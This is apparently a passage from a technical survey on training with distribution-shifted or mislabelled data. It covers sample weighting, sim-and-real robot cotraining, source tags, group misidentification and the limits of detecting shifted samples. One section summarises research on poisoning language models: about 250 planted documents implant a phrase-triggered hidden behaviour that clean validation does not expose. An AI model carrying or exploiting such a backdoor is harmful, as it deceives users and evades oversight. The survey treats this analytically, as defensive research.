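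Outside knowledge can also replace some of the missing data. Hanneke and Kpotufe showed that a simple procedure can combine the sources almost optimally using a ranking of their closeness to the target, without estimating the distances. When a distribution drifts slowly, the dates of the samples provide such a ranking.

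## When does one weight fail even though every shifted sample is known?

A developer can know the group of every sample, choose the best possible α and still get little from the shifted samples. This can happen because α is the same for every input, while the groups may disagree a lot on some inputs and not at all on others.

### Local votes

Chen and Feng analyse this with a quantity they call the *local vote*. A group's preference at an input is the probability of one label minus the probability of the other, so it is 0.6 if 80% of such cases are positive. The local vote is this preference multiplied by the density of the group's samples at that input. In the weighted objective the votes add up:

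combined vote = α × target vote + (1 − α) × shifted vote

With plenty of data and a flexible enough model, training approaches the classifier that predicts the sign of the combined vote at every input. (A network that can fit every training sample may ignore the weight altogether, which is a separate problem.)

Suppose the target vote at some input is 0.2 and the shifted vote is −0.3. Writing u for the shifted group's weight, 1 − α, the combined vote is

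(1 − u) × 0.2 − u × 0.3 = 0.2 − 0.5u

The preferred label is right when u is below 0.4 and wrong when it is above. At u = 0.3, the vote has already fallen to 0.05, a quarter of its original strength, so a small training set could easily produce the wrong label.

Where the groups disagree, the label flips once u passes 1/(1 + r), where r is the size of the shifted vote divided by the size of the target vote. Suppose that at another input the two preferences are equally strong but opposite, and shifted samples are three times as dense as target samples. Then r is 3 and the label flips at u = 0.25. Setting u to 0.3 therefore keeps the right label at the first input but reverses it at the second. The developer could lower u to 0.2, but that also reduces the shifted group's contribution wherever the two groups agree, including places where target samples are scarce and shifted samples help most.

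The running example has such a region too. The best threshold is 0 for the target group and 1.6 for the shifted group, so the groups disagree about every input in between. Close to the thresholds, each group's vote is roughly proportional to the input's distance from that group's threshold, and an input x flips when u passes about x/1.6. With unlimited shifted samples the oracle weight is 0.72, which reverses the label of every input between 0 and about 0.45. A single weight does serious harm only where it reverses strong preferences, and the target group's preference in this range is so weak that the reversals do almost no harm.

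Chen and Feng ran simulations with spiral arms, using 50 target samples and 1,000 shifted ones. When they rotated the shifted boundary by 135°, weighting the two groups equally made the votes nearly cancel in many places, and the predictions there changed from one training set to the next. Pooling the samples gave the shifted group 95% of the weight, and the predictions in those places were consistently wrong.

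### Why sources that agree with the target can differ in value

Two shifted groups can differ in usefulness even if both prefer the same label as the target at every input. Suppose both groups have the same inputs as the target and α is 0.5. If one group's preferences are three times as strong as the target's, the combined vote is twice the target vote everywhere. If the other group's preferences are half as strong as the target's, the combined vote is 0.75 times the target vote.

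This ratio determines what a mistake costs. Predicting the less likely label adds error in proportion to the vote, so one percentage point of excess error on the weighted mixture means half a point on the target with the first group and 1.33 points with the second. (Excess error is again the error above the lowest achievable.)

Confident labels also make the mixture easier to learn. If the positive label has a probability of 0.55 in the target group and 0.80 in the shifted group, its probability in an equal mixture is 0.675, and fewer samples are needed to show which label is more common. In one case in Chen and Feng, this reduces a term in the error bound from order N^(−2/3) to order N^(−3/4), where N is the effective sample size.

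How often each kind of case appears in each group also matters. Some kinds may be common in the target group but missing from the shifted group. For those cases, the combined vote is only α times the target vote, so at α = 0.1, one percentage point of excess error on the mixture could mean ten on the target. If the groups agree everywhere, the excess error on the target is at most 1/α times the excess error on the mixture.

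### From error on the mixture to error on the target

Chen and Feng turn these exchange rates into an exact result. Given a classifier's excess error on the weighted mixture, they calculate the largest excess error it could have on the target. The calculation has two parts:

1. Add up the target error from every input where the weighted votes tie or favour the wrong label. A classifier can make all these mistakes without any excess error on the mixture.
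2. Assign the classifier's excess error on the mixture to the remaining inputs, starting where each point of it causes the most target error.

One of their examples has three kinds of case, A, B and C, which are equally common in the target group and always positive there. In the shifted group, half the cases are A, a sixth are B and a third are C, and A and B are always negative. The table shows the result for equal group weights, converted from Chen and Feng's hinge loss to percentage points of misclassified cases.

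| Kind of case | Label preferred by the mixture | Excess mixture error if predicted negative | Target error if predicted negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | negative | 0 | 33.3 |
| B | positive | 8.3 | 33.3 |
| C | positive | 33.3 | 33.3 |

A classifier that is perfect for the mixture misclassifies a third of target cases. A classifier with an excess mixture error of 10 points could misclassify up to 68.3% of them: all of A, all of B and a small part of C.

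More shifted samples can lower the excess mixture error, but they don't remove the error on A. Changing the weight removes that error. A's label flips at u = 0.4, so any α above 0.6 preserves all three labels.

A weight can also do harm without reversing the preferred label at any input. If the shifted preferences are opposite to the target's and half as strong everywhere, one point of error on the mixture can correspond to two points on the target at u = 1/3 and four at u = 1/2. At u = 2/3 the votes tie at every input, and above that they favour the wrong label. Pooling reaches u = 2/3 once there are twice as many shifted samples as target samples.

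The conversion is exact in the sense that some classifier reaches the limit, but the classifier that training produces may do much better. Developers can't calculate the conversion because it requires knowing both distributions. It mainly helps explain why a low error on the weighted data may not carry over to the target.

### When the shifted labels are reversed

If the shifted labels are nearly always the opposite of the correct ones, they contain a lot of information, but using it requires reversing them. Chen and Feng prove that weighting can't replace this reversal for support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by a positive number that shrinks with distance.

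The theorem uses a simple problem. In both groups, inputs are spread evenly over a cube, and in the target group one label is more likely everywhere. The learner only has to find out which label that is. Target samples have it 75% to 81% of the time on average, while shifted samples have the opposite label 95% to 97.5% of the time. The learner may give each sample any weight of zero or more, choose the weights and settings after seeing all the data, and even know that the labels are reversed. But it must keep the original labels and return an exact solution of the weighted training problem.

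The proof considers training sets in which every sample, target or shifted, happens to have the wrong label. The support vector machine's score is then a sum of positive similarities multiplied by that one label, so the machine predicts the wrong label everywhere, whatever the weights. Reversing the majority label of the shifted samples gives the right answer.

In the worst case, the expected excess errors satisfy

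any nonnegative weighting: at least ½ × (1/4)^n × (19/20)^m

reversing the shifted majority: at most ⅝ × (19/100)^(m/2)

With one target sample and ten shifted ones, this means an error of at least 7.5% for weighting and at most 0.016% for reversal. When n is at most half of m, the ratio of weighting's error to reversal's grows exponentially with m.

The ratio exaggerates the practical importance of the result. With 20 target and 40 shifted samples, the lower bound for weighting is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is too small to matter, because a training set with only wrong labels is so unlikely. A developer with that many target samples could ignore the shifted group. The theorem therefore describes a missed benefit when target samples are extremely scarce, but does not show that weighting does substantial harm in larger samples.

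The same reasoning would apply to any learner that always predicts the only label in its training set, but the theorem doesn't cover neural networks, approximate solutions or negative weights. Reversed labels alone are not enough to make weighting fail. If some shifted samples have the right label, a method that weights each sample separately could keep only those. Chen and Feng leave open whether this would reach the best possible error.

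Correction can also be less drastic than reversal. Wang and Ning (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift*, fit a support vector machine to the shifted samples, then move or rotate its boundary to minimise errors on half of the target samples. They use the other half to choose between the corrected boundary, the original one and a boundary learned from target samples alone, but they do not include a weighted fit among the candidates.

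This helps when the correction is simpler than the boundary. A complicated boundary might need only a shift in one direction, which a few target samples can determine. In the running example it doesn't help, because the boundary and the correction are each a single number. Estimating the correction from the target samples gives the target-only threshold again.

### Discarding samples or varying their weight

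Discarding the whole shifted group is the same as setting α to 1. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared discarding with weighting in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*. They used human demonstrations to train a robot arm to push a T-shaped block into position, and added 500 or 2,000 simulated demonstrations.

| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data only | Successes with the best weighted mixture |
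|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

When trained on 150 real demonstrations alone, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. Adding simulated data made the robot slightly worse, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Developers can also discard the worst samples. In *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) cite a robotics project, Dexora, that improved its results by discarding 80% of its demonstrations for jerky movement. They argue that discarding these demonstrations wastes data, because a clumsy demonstration may still follow a good plan.

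A more flexible approach gives different weights to different parts of the problem. In the earlier example, a hospital measures ten substances, only one of which is shifted, and a single oracle weight gives a total squared error of 0.020. With a separate weight for each substance, the hospital could take the nine unshifted averages entirely from the outside records and use α = 0.72 for the tenth, which would lower the total to 0.0072. But it would have to know which substance is shifted.

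For classification, the ideal weight at each input depends on the target vote there, which the learner is trying to find out. The difficulty is greatest near the target boundary. *Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data* (2023) models a shifted group whose reliability varies between inputs. In its theory, reliability near that boundary determines how the error falls in large samples.

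Wei, Pfaff and colleagues avoid estimating votes by using a property of *diffusion models*, which generate an output by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. When such a model controls a robot, it determines the overall plan at high noise levels and the fine movements at low ones. A clumsy demonstration with a good plan can therefore contribute to training at high noise levels only, while a demonstration of the wrong task with useful grasping movements can contribute at low levels.

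Noise also makes the groups harder to tell apart. If D is the largest distance between any two possible outputs and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, then

distance between the noisy distributions ≤ original distance × D / (2σ)

Here "distance" means the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event. At high enough noise, the shifted samples are almost as good as target samples.

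Wei, Pfaff and colleagues compared this method with a weighted mixture, using shifted data from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of 2.4 million robot recordings. Their method outperformed the mixture by up to 33% on two real tasks. It also kept improving as they added shifted data, while the weighted mixture levelled off.

### Training on the shifted samples first

Another option is to train on the shifted samples and then continue on the target samples. In simple problems this amounts to weighting, with the length of the second stage in place of α. Suppose the running example's learner starts from the threshold of the shifted samples and, at each step, moves a tenth of the remaining way towards the threshold of the target samples. After k steps, the target weight is

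α = 1 − 0.9^k

Twelve steps give α = 0.72, the oracle weight for unlimited shifted samples. If the second stage runs too long, the result is target-only training.

The order of training data can matter more in neural networks. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues found that mixing real and simulated demonstrations throughout training worked better than training on simulated ones first and then real ones. Further training on real data after the mixture didn't consistently help.

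Research on language models has found a different result. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides a fixed amount of training on music data between an early stage, where it is mixed with other text, and a later stage on music alone. Moving more of the music data to the early stage made the model worse on music immediately after training, but after further training on chemistry, the model retained more of what it had learned about music. The best order therefore depends on whether the developer will train the model again. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports better results from a compromise, which is to keep some of the earlier data in the second stage. Both papers compare training schedules with one another rather than comparing a two-stage schedule with a well-chosen α.

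### Separate output layers and source tags

A network can also learn from both groups without having to give them the same answers. With *separate output layers*, the groups share most of the network but each has its own final layer, and the developer uses only the target group's final layer after training. Opposite labels for the same input then no longer cancel in the output, though they may still conflict in the shared layers. The data-enriched regression of Chen, Owen and Shi is a similar linear method. With as few as 5 or 10 coefficients, it had much lower squared errors than target-only training when the shift was small, but that does not show how separate output layers in a neural network would compare with a well-chosen weight.

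*Source tags* are a simpler way to separate the groups. The developer adds each sample's origin to its input, then sets this tag to the target group's value when using the model. A simulated picture and a real one that look identical are then different inputs, so the model can learn a separate answer for each.

Wei, Agarwal and colleagues found that telling the groups apart matters when they require different behaviour. In tests between two simulators with different physics, making the pictures look identical lowered the success rate, and adding a tag restored it. When the physics was the same, identical pictures helped. The networks trained on real and simulated data also kept the groups apart without tags. A simple classifier could identify an input's group from the activity in the last layer with 74% to 93% accuracy.

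But complete separation would prevent the network from applying what it learns from one group to the other. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, therefore combined tags with *alignment*, which trains the network to represent real and simulated scenes similarly. They tested three tasks, including hanging up a mug, with 50 real and about 3,000 simulated demonstrations per task.

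| Training method | Successes in 90 real trials |
|---|---|
| Real data only | 25 |
| Weighted mixture | 46 |
| Weighted mixture with tags | 46 |
| Weighted mixture with alignment | 43 |
| Weighted mixture with tags and alignment | 56 or 63, depending on a setting |

Tags or alignment alone did not improve on weighting, but combining them did. The gain from 46 to 56 is about 1.5 standard errors, and the gain from 46 to 63 is about 2.6. All the mixture results use the best of three weights for each task, picked on the same trials, so they are probably somewhat too high. In a small artificial problem, Lei and colleagues attributed about 50% of the variation in error to how the two groups were represented and 20% to the weight. Changing the weight made almost no difference when the representations overlapped completely or not at all.

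Tags have also worked in language models, although they were compared with untagged training, not with weighting. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) places each document's web address before its text as a tag, then omits the tags for the last 10% of training so that the model also works without them. Tests with scrambled addresses suggest that the tags mainly help by grouping documents by source.

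According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens (word fragments) with web addresses matched one trained on 100 billion without them. Labels for topic or quality did not speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores could also help, but that combining two useful kinds of tag brought no further gain.

The benefit also depends on how much the input reveals about its source. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages, with a tag naming the grammar behind each text. Training with tags improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not short ones, because the models became worse at working out the grammar from little text.

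## What happens when some samples are put in the wrong group?

A developer sorts the samples into a *presumed target group*, which holds every sample they take for a target sample, and a *flagged group*, which holds the rest. The *miss rate* ε is the share of shifted samples that end up in the presumed target group, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of target samples that end up in the flagged group. Misses bring back the bias that weighting was meant to control, and false alarms waste good data.

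### Missed samples in the running example

Suppose that the developer makes no false alarms and that misses are random, perhaps because some records of origin went missing. The presumed target group then holds n target samples and about εm shifted ones. Write q for the share of shifted samples in it:

q = εm / (n + εm)

Training on this group alone is pooled training with εm shifted samples, so the break-even formula for pooling applies. The result is worse than clean target-only training once

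εm > n / (nδ² − 1)

which is the same as δ²q being greater than 1/n.

The developer can also give the flagged group a small weight u. This lowers the variance by about 2u/(n + εm) and raises the squared bias by about 2uδ²q(1 − q). With clean groups, the increase in squared bias was proportional to u², so a small enough weight always helped. Here it is proportional to u because the presumed target group is already biased in the same direction as the flagged one. Since 1 − q equals n/(n + εm), the increase in squared bias exceeds the reduction in variance when δ²q is greater than 1/n, the same condition as before.

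In the running example, the limit is about 64 missed samples, or 39% of the presumed target group. With fewer missed samples, the best weight on the flagged group is positive, and the result is better than clean target-only training. At the limit, the best nonnegative weight is zero. With more missed samples, the developer's best option is to ignore the flagged group, but the missed samples still make the result worse than clean target-only training.

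The table shows squared errors for a miss rate of 5%. Clean target-only training has an error of 0.0100 in every row.

| Shifted samples m | Missed samples | Best weight on flagged group | Error at that weight | Error at oracle weight, no misses | Error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.0081 | 0.0080 | 0.0100 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.0079 | 0.0075 | 0.0147 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.0095 | 0.0073 | 0.0221 |
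| 1,282 | 64 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0073 | 0.0228 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 0.0194 | 0.0072 | 0.0252 |
| without limit | without limit | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0072 | 0.0256 |

The error falls until there are about 150 shifted samples and then rises, so weighting no longer prevents the reversal. Sorting with a 5% miss rate moves the break-even point from 64 shifted samples to about 1,280, and a 1% miss rate would move it to about 6,400. The break-even point never disappears, because the harm depends on the number of missed samples. To stay below it, a developer who collects ten times as many shifted samples needs one-tenth the miss rate.

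The weights in the table also assume that the developer knows about the misses. If the developer instead uses the best weight for clean groups, the break-even point falls to about 870 shifted samples.

These figures hold only for this model, in which every shifted sample has the same modest shift. If nδ² is 1 or less, random misses never do net harm. As the number of target samples grows, the limit falls towards 1/δ², or 39 missed samples. At m = 10,000, the misses cause only about one more classification mistake per 1,200 cases than clean target-only training.

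### The cost of false alarms

Random false alarms add no bias to the presumed target group, but they shrink it. If the developer wrongly flags 20 of the 100 target samples as shifted, training on only the other 80 gives a squared error of 0.0125. Adding unlimited shifted samples at the best weight lowers the error to 0.0084, compared with 0.0072 if there were no false alarms. The flagged target samples are still used, but they have little effect because the shifted samples far outnumber them. The increase in error is limited, since the developer can't lose more target samples than there are.

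False alarms also make misses more harmful, because fewer target samples remain to dilute them. With 5% misses and 20% false alarms, the break-even point drops from about 1,280 shifted samples to about 530.

When shifted samples are very numerous, flagging too many samples can therefore reduce the error. At m = 10,000, a developer who accepts 20% false alarms to cut the miss rate from 5% to 0.1% lowers the squared error from 0.0194 to 0.0091.

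If both error rates reach 50%, the two groups have the same composition and weighting can't correct anything. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for methods that give rare groups more weight. As random errors in the group labels increase, accuracy on the worst-served group falls smoothly to the level of unweighted training.

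A low rate of labelling errors can do a lot of damage when one group is rare. In one example from Stromberg and colleagues, two rare groups each make up 2% of the data and two common ones 48% each. If 5% of the labels that separate a rare group from its common counterpart are wrong, the rare group appears to make up 4.3% of the data, and more than half of the samples labelled as rare belong to the common group. On several public datasets with 5% wrong labels, they got better results by ignoring the given group labels and assigning to the rare group the samples that a simple model misclassified.

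### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how many samples are in the wrong group can subtract their effect. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, use such a correction to separate positive and negative cases in two mixed groups. The same algebra applies to target and shifted samples. If a is the share of target samples in the presumed target group and b their share in the flagged group, then

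target loss = [(1 − b) × loss on presumed target group − (1 − a) × loss on flagged group] / (a − b)

where each loss is an expected value. With 5% misses and m = 10,000, a is 1/6 and b is 0. The corrected threshold is then six times the threshold of the presumed target group minus five times that of the flagged group.

This removes the bias but multiplies the noise. The variance of the corrected threshold is

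1/n + εm / ((1 − ε)n²)

or 0.063 here, more than three times the squared error of 0.0194 without the correction. Full subtraction would pay only if the shift were above about 0.30 standard deviations. The best partial subtraction lowers the error to 0.0180, still well above the 0.0100 from clean target samples. The noise grows without limit as the two groups become more alike, because a − b approaches zero.

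The correction is also sensitive to errors in ε. If the developer assumes a miss rate of 4% when it is 5%, the corrected threshold is still 0.08 too far right, half the original shift. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) derives the same kind of error for learning from positive and unlabelled samples, where the remaining bias is proportional to the error in the assumed share. *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (2017) studies the harder problem of recovering the original distributions when the shares are unknown.

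Neural networks add a further difficulty because a flexible network can lower the corrected loss by doing extremely badly on the samples whose loss the formula subtracts. The estimated loss may then become negative, which a true loss never is, and the network overfits. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017) proposed an estimate that can't go below zero, and Kumagai and colleagues take absolute values for the same purpose.

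In *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025), one such repair, taking absolute values, raised the proposed method's accuracy by 6 to 53 percentage points across nine settings with small images. But an older method with plain subtraction was the most accurate in all three settings with handwritten digits, so subtraction can work without a repair.

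### When the errors are not random

All these calculations assume that missed samples are typical of the shifted group. A detector that looks for unusual samples will mostly miss the ones that resemble target samples, and this usually softens the harm. Suppose that half of 10,000 shifted samples lie 0.08 standard deviations too far right and the other half 0.24, so that the average is still 0.16. With 500 misses, training on the presumed target group alone has these squared errors:

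| Which shifted samples the detector misses | Squared error |
|---|---|
| only those shifted by 0.08 | 0.0061 |
| a random selection, shifted by 0.16 on average | 0.0194 |
| only those shifted by 0.24 | 0.0417 |

In the first row, the misses do more good than harm. At a shift of 0.08, nδ² is 0.64, so there is no break-even point.

Samples that look alike can still be labelled by different standards. For example, two screening programmes may use identical scanners but disagree about which borderline scans need a recall. A detector that examines only the scans would miss the other programme's samples because they look the same, and their labels would still pull the model towards that programme's standard.

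Selective false alarms are worse than random ones. A detector may score a rare target case as just as unusual as a shifted sample. Suppose it flags the highest 5% of target samples in each class of the running example. Losing a random 5% would raise the squared error from 0.0100 to 0.0105. Losing the highest 5% would move the threshold 0.11 standard deviations to the left and raise the error to about 0.020. More target samples would not remove this bias, because the detector would flag the highest 5% of those too.

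Image detectors show this pattern. In *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) used three datasets in which the most common class had far more training images than the rarest, 100 times as many in two of them. Detection errors were substantially more frequent for the rare classes. They give skin cancer as an example of where this matters, because a system has to tell rare but known lesions from unknown ones. *VMF-GOS* (2026) describes detectors that flag samples from rare target classes as shifted and assign shifted samples to common classes.

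A single cut-off for the whole dataset contributes to the problem. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports tests in which one cut-off gave very different false alarm rates for different classes, while a separate cut-off for each class kept the rate close to 5% for every class. Separate cut-offs help only with categories that the developer has labelled, so a rare kind of case within a common class could still be put in the wrong group.

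Text filters for language models also remove text about some groups more often than others, although they look for offensive or low-quality text instead of distribution shift. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined 72,659 web sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. A blocklist of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged sentences mentioning cisgender people more often, but by a smaller margin. In a separate sample of 500 sentences, annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged. That sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed, so the figure does not estimate the usual false alarm rate.

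*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that text-quality filters also tend to remove minority dialects and languages with little available text, and that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar sources favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. If the target distribution includes speakers of those dialects, the developer loses the samples that are hardest to replace.

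### Choosing the weight with contaminated validation data

De Silva and colleagues point out that validation data for a real problem usually comes from the same collection as the training data. Imperfect sorting therefore affects both.

Suppose the developer in the running example has 1,000 shifted samples, misses 5% of them, and tunes the weight on a large validation set with the same contamination. A third of that set is shifted, so the threshold that does best on it is 0.053 standard deviations too far right. The threshold from the presumed target group has exactly this bias, so it appears unbiased on the validation set. The flagged group also appears closer to the target than it is. As a result, validation error is lowest when the flagged group has a weight of 0.35, although the best weight for the real target is 0.05. The squared error rises from 0.0095, slightly better than clean target-only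 training, to 0.0112, which is worse.

Random mistakes in the validation labels are less serious. If a random share p of the labels in a two-class problem is flipped, a model with true accuracy A has a measured accuracy of p + (1 − 2p)A. When p is below one half, the most accurate model still has the highest measured accuracy. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that a noisy validation set can be reliable under assumptions of this kind. Shifted samples break those assumptions because they favour models that suit the shifted group.

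A small clean reference sample may be more useful than a large one that contains errors. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests a weighting method on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background is a misleading clue. With the full reference set, the lowest accuracy for any group was 90.9%. It fell to 82.5% when 30% of the reference pictures had wrong class labels, but only to 89.8% when the set was reduced to about 60 correctly labelled pictures.

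*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) similarly recommends spending a limited labelling budget on a separate target set. Its method lost little accuracy when up to 40% of the labels in the reweighted data were wrong, but it relied on the target set being of good quality. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) likewise warns that an unrepresentative validation set is likely to lead to a poor choice of how much of each kind of text to use for a language model.

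### A general bound on the harm from wrong weights

A sample in the wrong group gets the wrong weight, so results about errors in weights apply here too. van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, bounds the *regret*, which is a model's excess loss compared with the best available model. Write w for the right weights and v for the weights used in training. Then

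regret under w ≤ regret under v + 4c² × (average of (1 − v/w)²)

The average is taken over the training distribution, and c is a constant that links the variability of the weighted loss to the regret. The last term does not shrink as the training set grows, unless the weights improve. Halving every relative error in the weights divides this term by four.

The theorem requires the root mean square of 1 − v/w to be below one half, so it does not apply in many cases of misidentification. In the running example with 1,000 shifted samples, the oracle gives each target sample 26.6 times the weight of a shifted one. A shifted sample mistaken for a target sample therefore gets 26.6 times its proper weight, and one such miss among the 1,100 training samples violates the condition. With 200 shifted samples, the condition allows two misses. In both cases it allows any number of false alarms, where target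 samples are mistaken for shifted ones, because underweighting a sample never produces a relative error above 1.

Small errors in the weights matter much less when one of the available models is the best possible predictor for every input and the weights depend only on the inputs. The right model is then the same under any positive weights, and the fourth power of the relative error replaces the square. This could apply to a pure shift in inputs, but not to the running example, where the two groups need different thresholds.

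### Samples that someone planted

An attacker who plants samples can choose how harmful each one is. In the threshold example, one missed sample ten standard deviations away adds about as much squared error as the random variation in the 100 target samples.

Clipping, which limits how much an extreme sample can contribute, reduces this danger but also weakens rare, genuine examples. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) analysed this trade-off in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They proved that in smooth models the harm from a small contaminated share is generally proportional to the square of that share, so halving the share leaves a quarter of the harm. In their language-model experiments, the harm scaled with other powers of the share, which varied with model size and training length.

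They then built a model in which rare, extreme examples carry useful information and the clipping level adapts to the contamination. For one degree of extremeness, the harm is proportional to the contaminated share raised to the power 0.6 when data are limited relative to the number of parameters. Halving the share then leaves about two-thirds of the harm, so better detection helps much less than the square law would suggest.

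These results concern general quality. An attacker may instead want a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of this attack depended far more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the training data. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and about 250 planted documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

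A very low miss rate may therefore not be enough. If an attacker plants 250,000 documents and a filter removes 99.9% of them, 250 remain. Tuning α would not reveal the problem, even on a perfectly clean validation set, because the model behaves normally on prompts without the phrase.

Later training can weaken planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly reduced the effect, at a rate that depended on how the planted samples had been mixed in. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that planted comments made models favour one of two names, without any hidden phrase. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 3 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001% of the text and by 19 points at 0.1%. After training to follow instructions, that model kept about 40% of the effect, while models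 with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

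## Can shifted samples be told apart in principle?

A developer who has no record of where each sample came from has to sort the samples by what they look like. Even a developer who knew both distributions perfectly could tell the samples apart only to the extent that the distributions differ, and in the running example they hardly differ.

### The best possible detector

Suppose the developer knows both the shifted and the target distribution exactly. The best detector then computes each sample's *likelihood ratio*, its probability density under the shifted distribution divided by its density under the target distribution. It flags a sample as shifted if the ratio is above a cut-off. A higher cut-off gives fewer false alarms but more misses. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other detector with the same false alarm rate has a lower miss rate.

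In the running example, the target and shifted samples of each class follow bell curves of the same width, with centres 0.16 standard deviations apart. With equal numbers of target and shifted samples, the best cut-off lies halfway between the two centres. A detector using this cut-off is right 53.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 53.2% is Φ(0.16/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. More data or a larger network would not raise this accuracy, because the cut-off is already calculated from the exact distributions.

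Accuracy is misleading when the groups differ in size. With 100 target samples and 1,000 shifted ones, the most accurate detector flags practically every sample as shifted, because it accepts only those more than 14 standard deviations below the target average. It is right 91% of the time but leaves no target group to train on.

To miss no more than 5% of the shifted samples, as in the earlier examples, the detector here would also have to flag 93% of the target samples.

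Sorting also distorts the group that remains. With equal numbers and the halfway cut-off, the presumed target group contains only the lower part of each curve. A threshold learned from that group would lie about 0.72 standard deviations too far left, more than four times the shift the sorting was supposed to remove.

### Useful shifted samples are hard to find

The results change when each sample consists of many measurements. Suppose each sample has d independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, and D is the straight-line distance between the two groups' averages. Only a sample's position along the line between the averages helps to identify it, so the best detector has an accuracy of Φ(D/2) when the groups are the same size. At the oracle weight, an unlimited supply of shifted samples is worth d/D² target samples. This is the earlier ceiling of 1/δ², with δ² replaced by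 the average squared shift per measurement, D²/d.

| Measurements d | Shift length D | Accuracy of the best detector | Worth of unlimited shifted samples, in target samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 53% | 39 |
| 1 | 2 | 84% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 2 | 84% | 25 |
| 100 | 4 | 98% | 6 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 98% | 625 |

For a fixed number of measurements, a smaller shift makes the shifted samples more useful but harder to identify. More measurements ease this conflict. Identifying shifted samples with 95% accuracy requires a D of about 3.3. With d measurements, unlimited shifted samples are then worth about d/11 target samples, so reaching the 39 in the running example would take about 420 measurements.

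The conflict nearly disappears if every measurement has the same small shift. With a shift of 0.16 in each, the shifted samples are worth 39 target samples regardless of the number of measurements. But the best detector's accuracy rises from 53% with one measurement to 79% with 100 and 99.4% with 1,000.

This calculation assumes that the distributions are bell curves differing only in their averages, that the task is to estimate those averages, and that the detector is given the direction of the shift. If the detector instead had to estimate the target averages from 100 clean samples, its accuracy with 100 measurements and D = 2 would fall from 84% to about 81%.

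In real data, the features that reveal a sample's origin may not be the ones that matter for the task. For example, a detector can easily find film grain, which may do little harm, but miss a potentially very harmful difference in labelling standards.

### Why a batch is easier to recognise than its members

Shifted samples often arrive together, for example as the records of one hospital. The average of b samples varies less than a single sample, with a standard deviation of 1/√b, so in the running example the best detector for a whole batch has an accuracy of Φ(0.16√b/2). Its accuracy is 79% for a batch of 100 and 99.4% for a batch of 1,000, the same as for 100 and 1,000 measurements. These figures again assume that the target average is known. With only 100 target samples to compare against, a standard test would miss the shift more than half the time, no matter how large the batch is.

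A batch may also mix the two groups. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied when a statistician can tell that a few of many measurements come from a shifted bell curve. Suppose a batch of a million samples contains 250 from a curve centred 3 standard deviations above the ordinary average. By chance, about 32 ordinary samples lie more than 4 standard deviations above that average. The shifted samples add about 40, and a total of 72 is high enough that the batch almost certainly contains samples from another curve. Yet nearly half of those 72 samples are ordinary, and the other 210 shifted samples lie among the rest of the batch.

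Their test is based on an idea of the statistician John Tukey, who called it *higher criticism*. It compares the number of extreme samples with the number expected by chance, at many different cut-offs, and uses the largest standardised difference. For N samples, of which N^(1−β) come from a curve shifted by √(2r × ln N), detection is possible in very large batches if

r > β − ½

when β is between ½ and ¾, with a different formula for rarer shifted samples. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds wherever the likelihood ratio does, without knowing the share of shifted samples or the size of the shift. They also distinguish a smaller region, with larger shifts, in which a statistician can estimate the individual shifts as well as detect that some exist. Between the two limits, a developer could learn that a training set is contaminated without learning which samples to remove.

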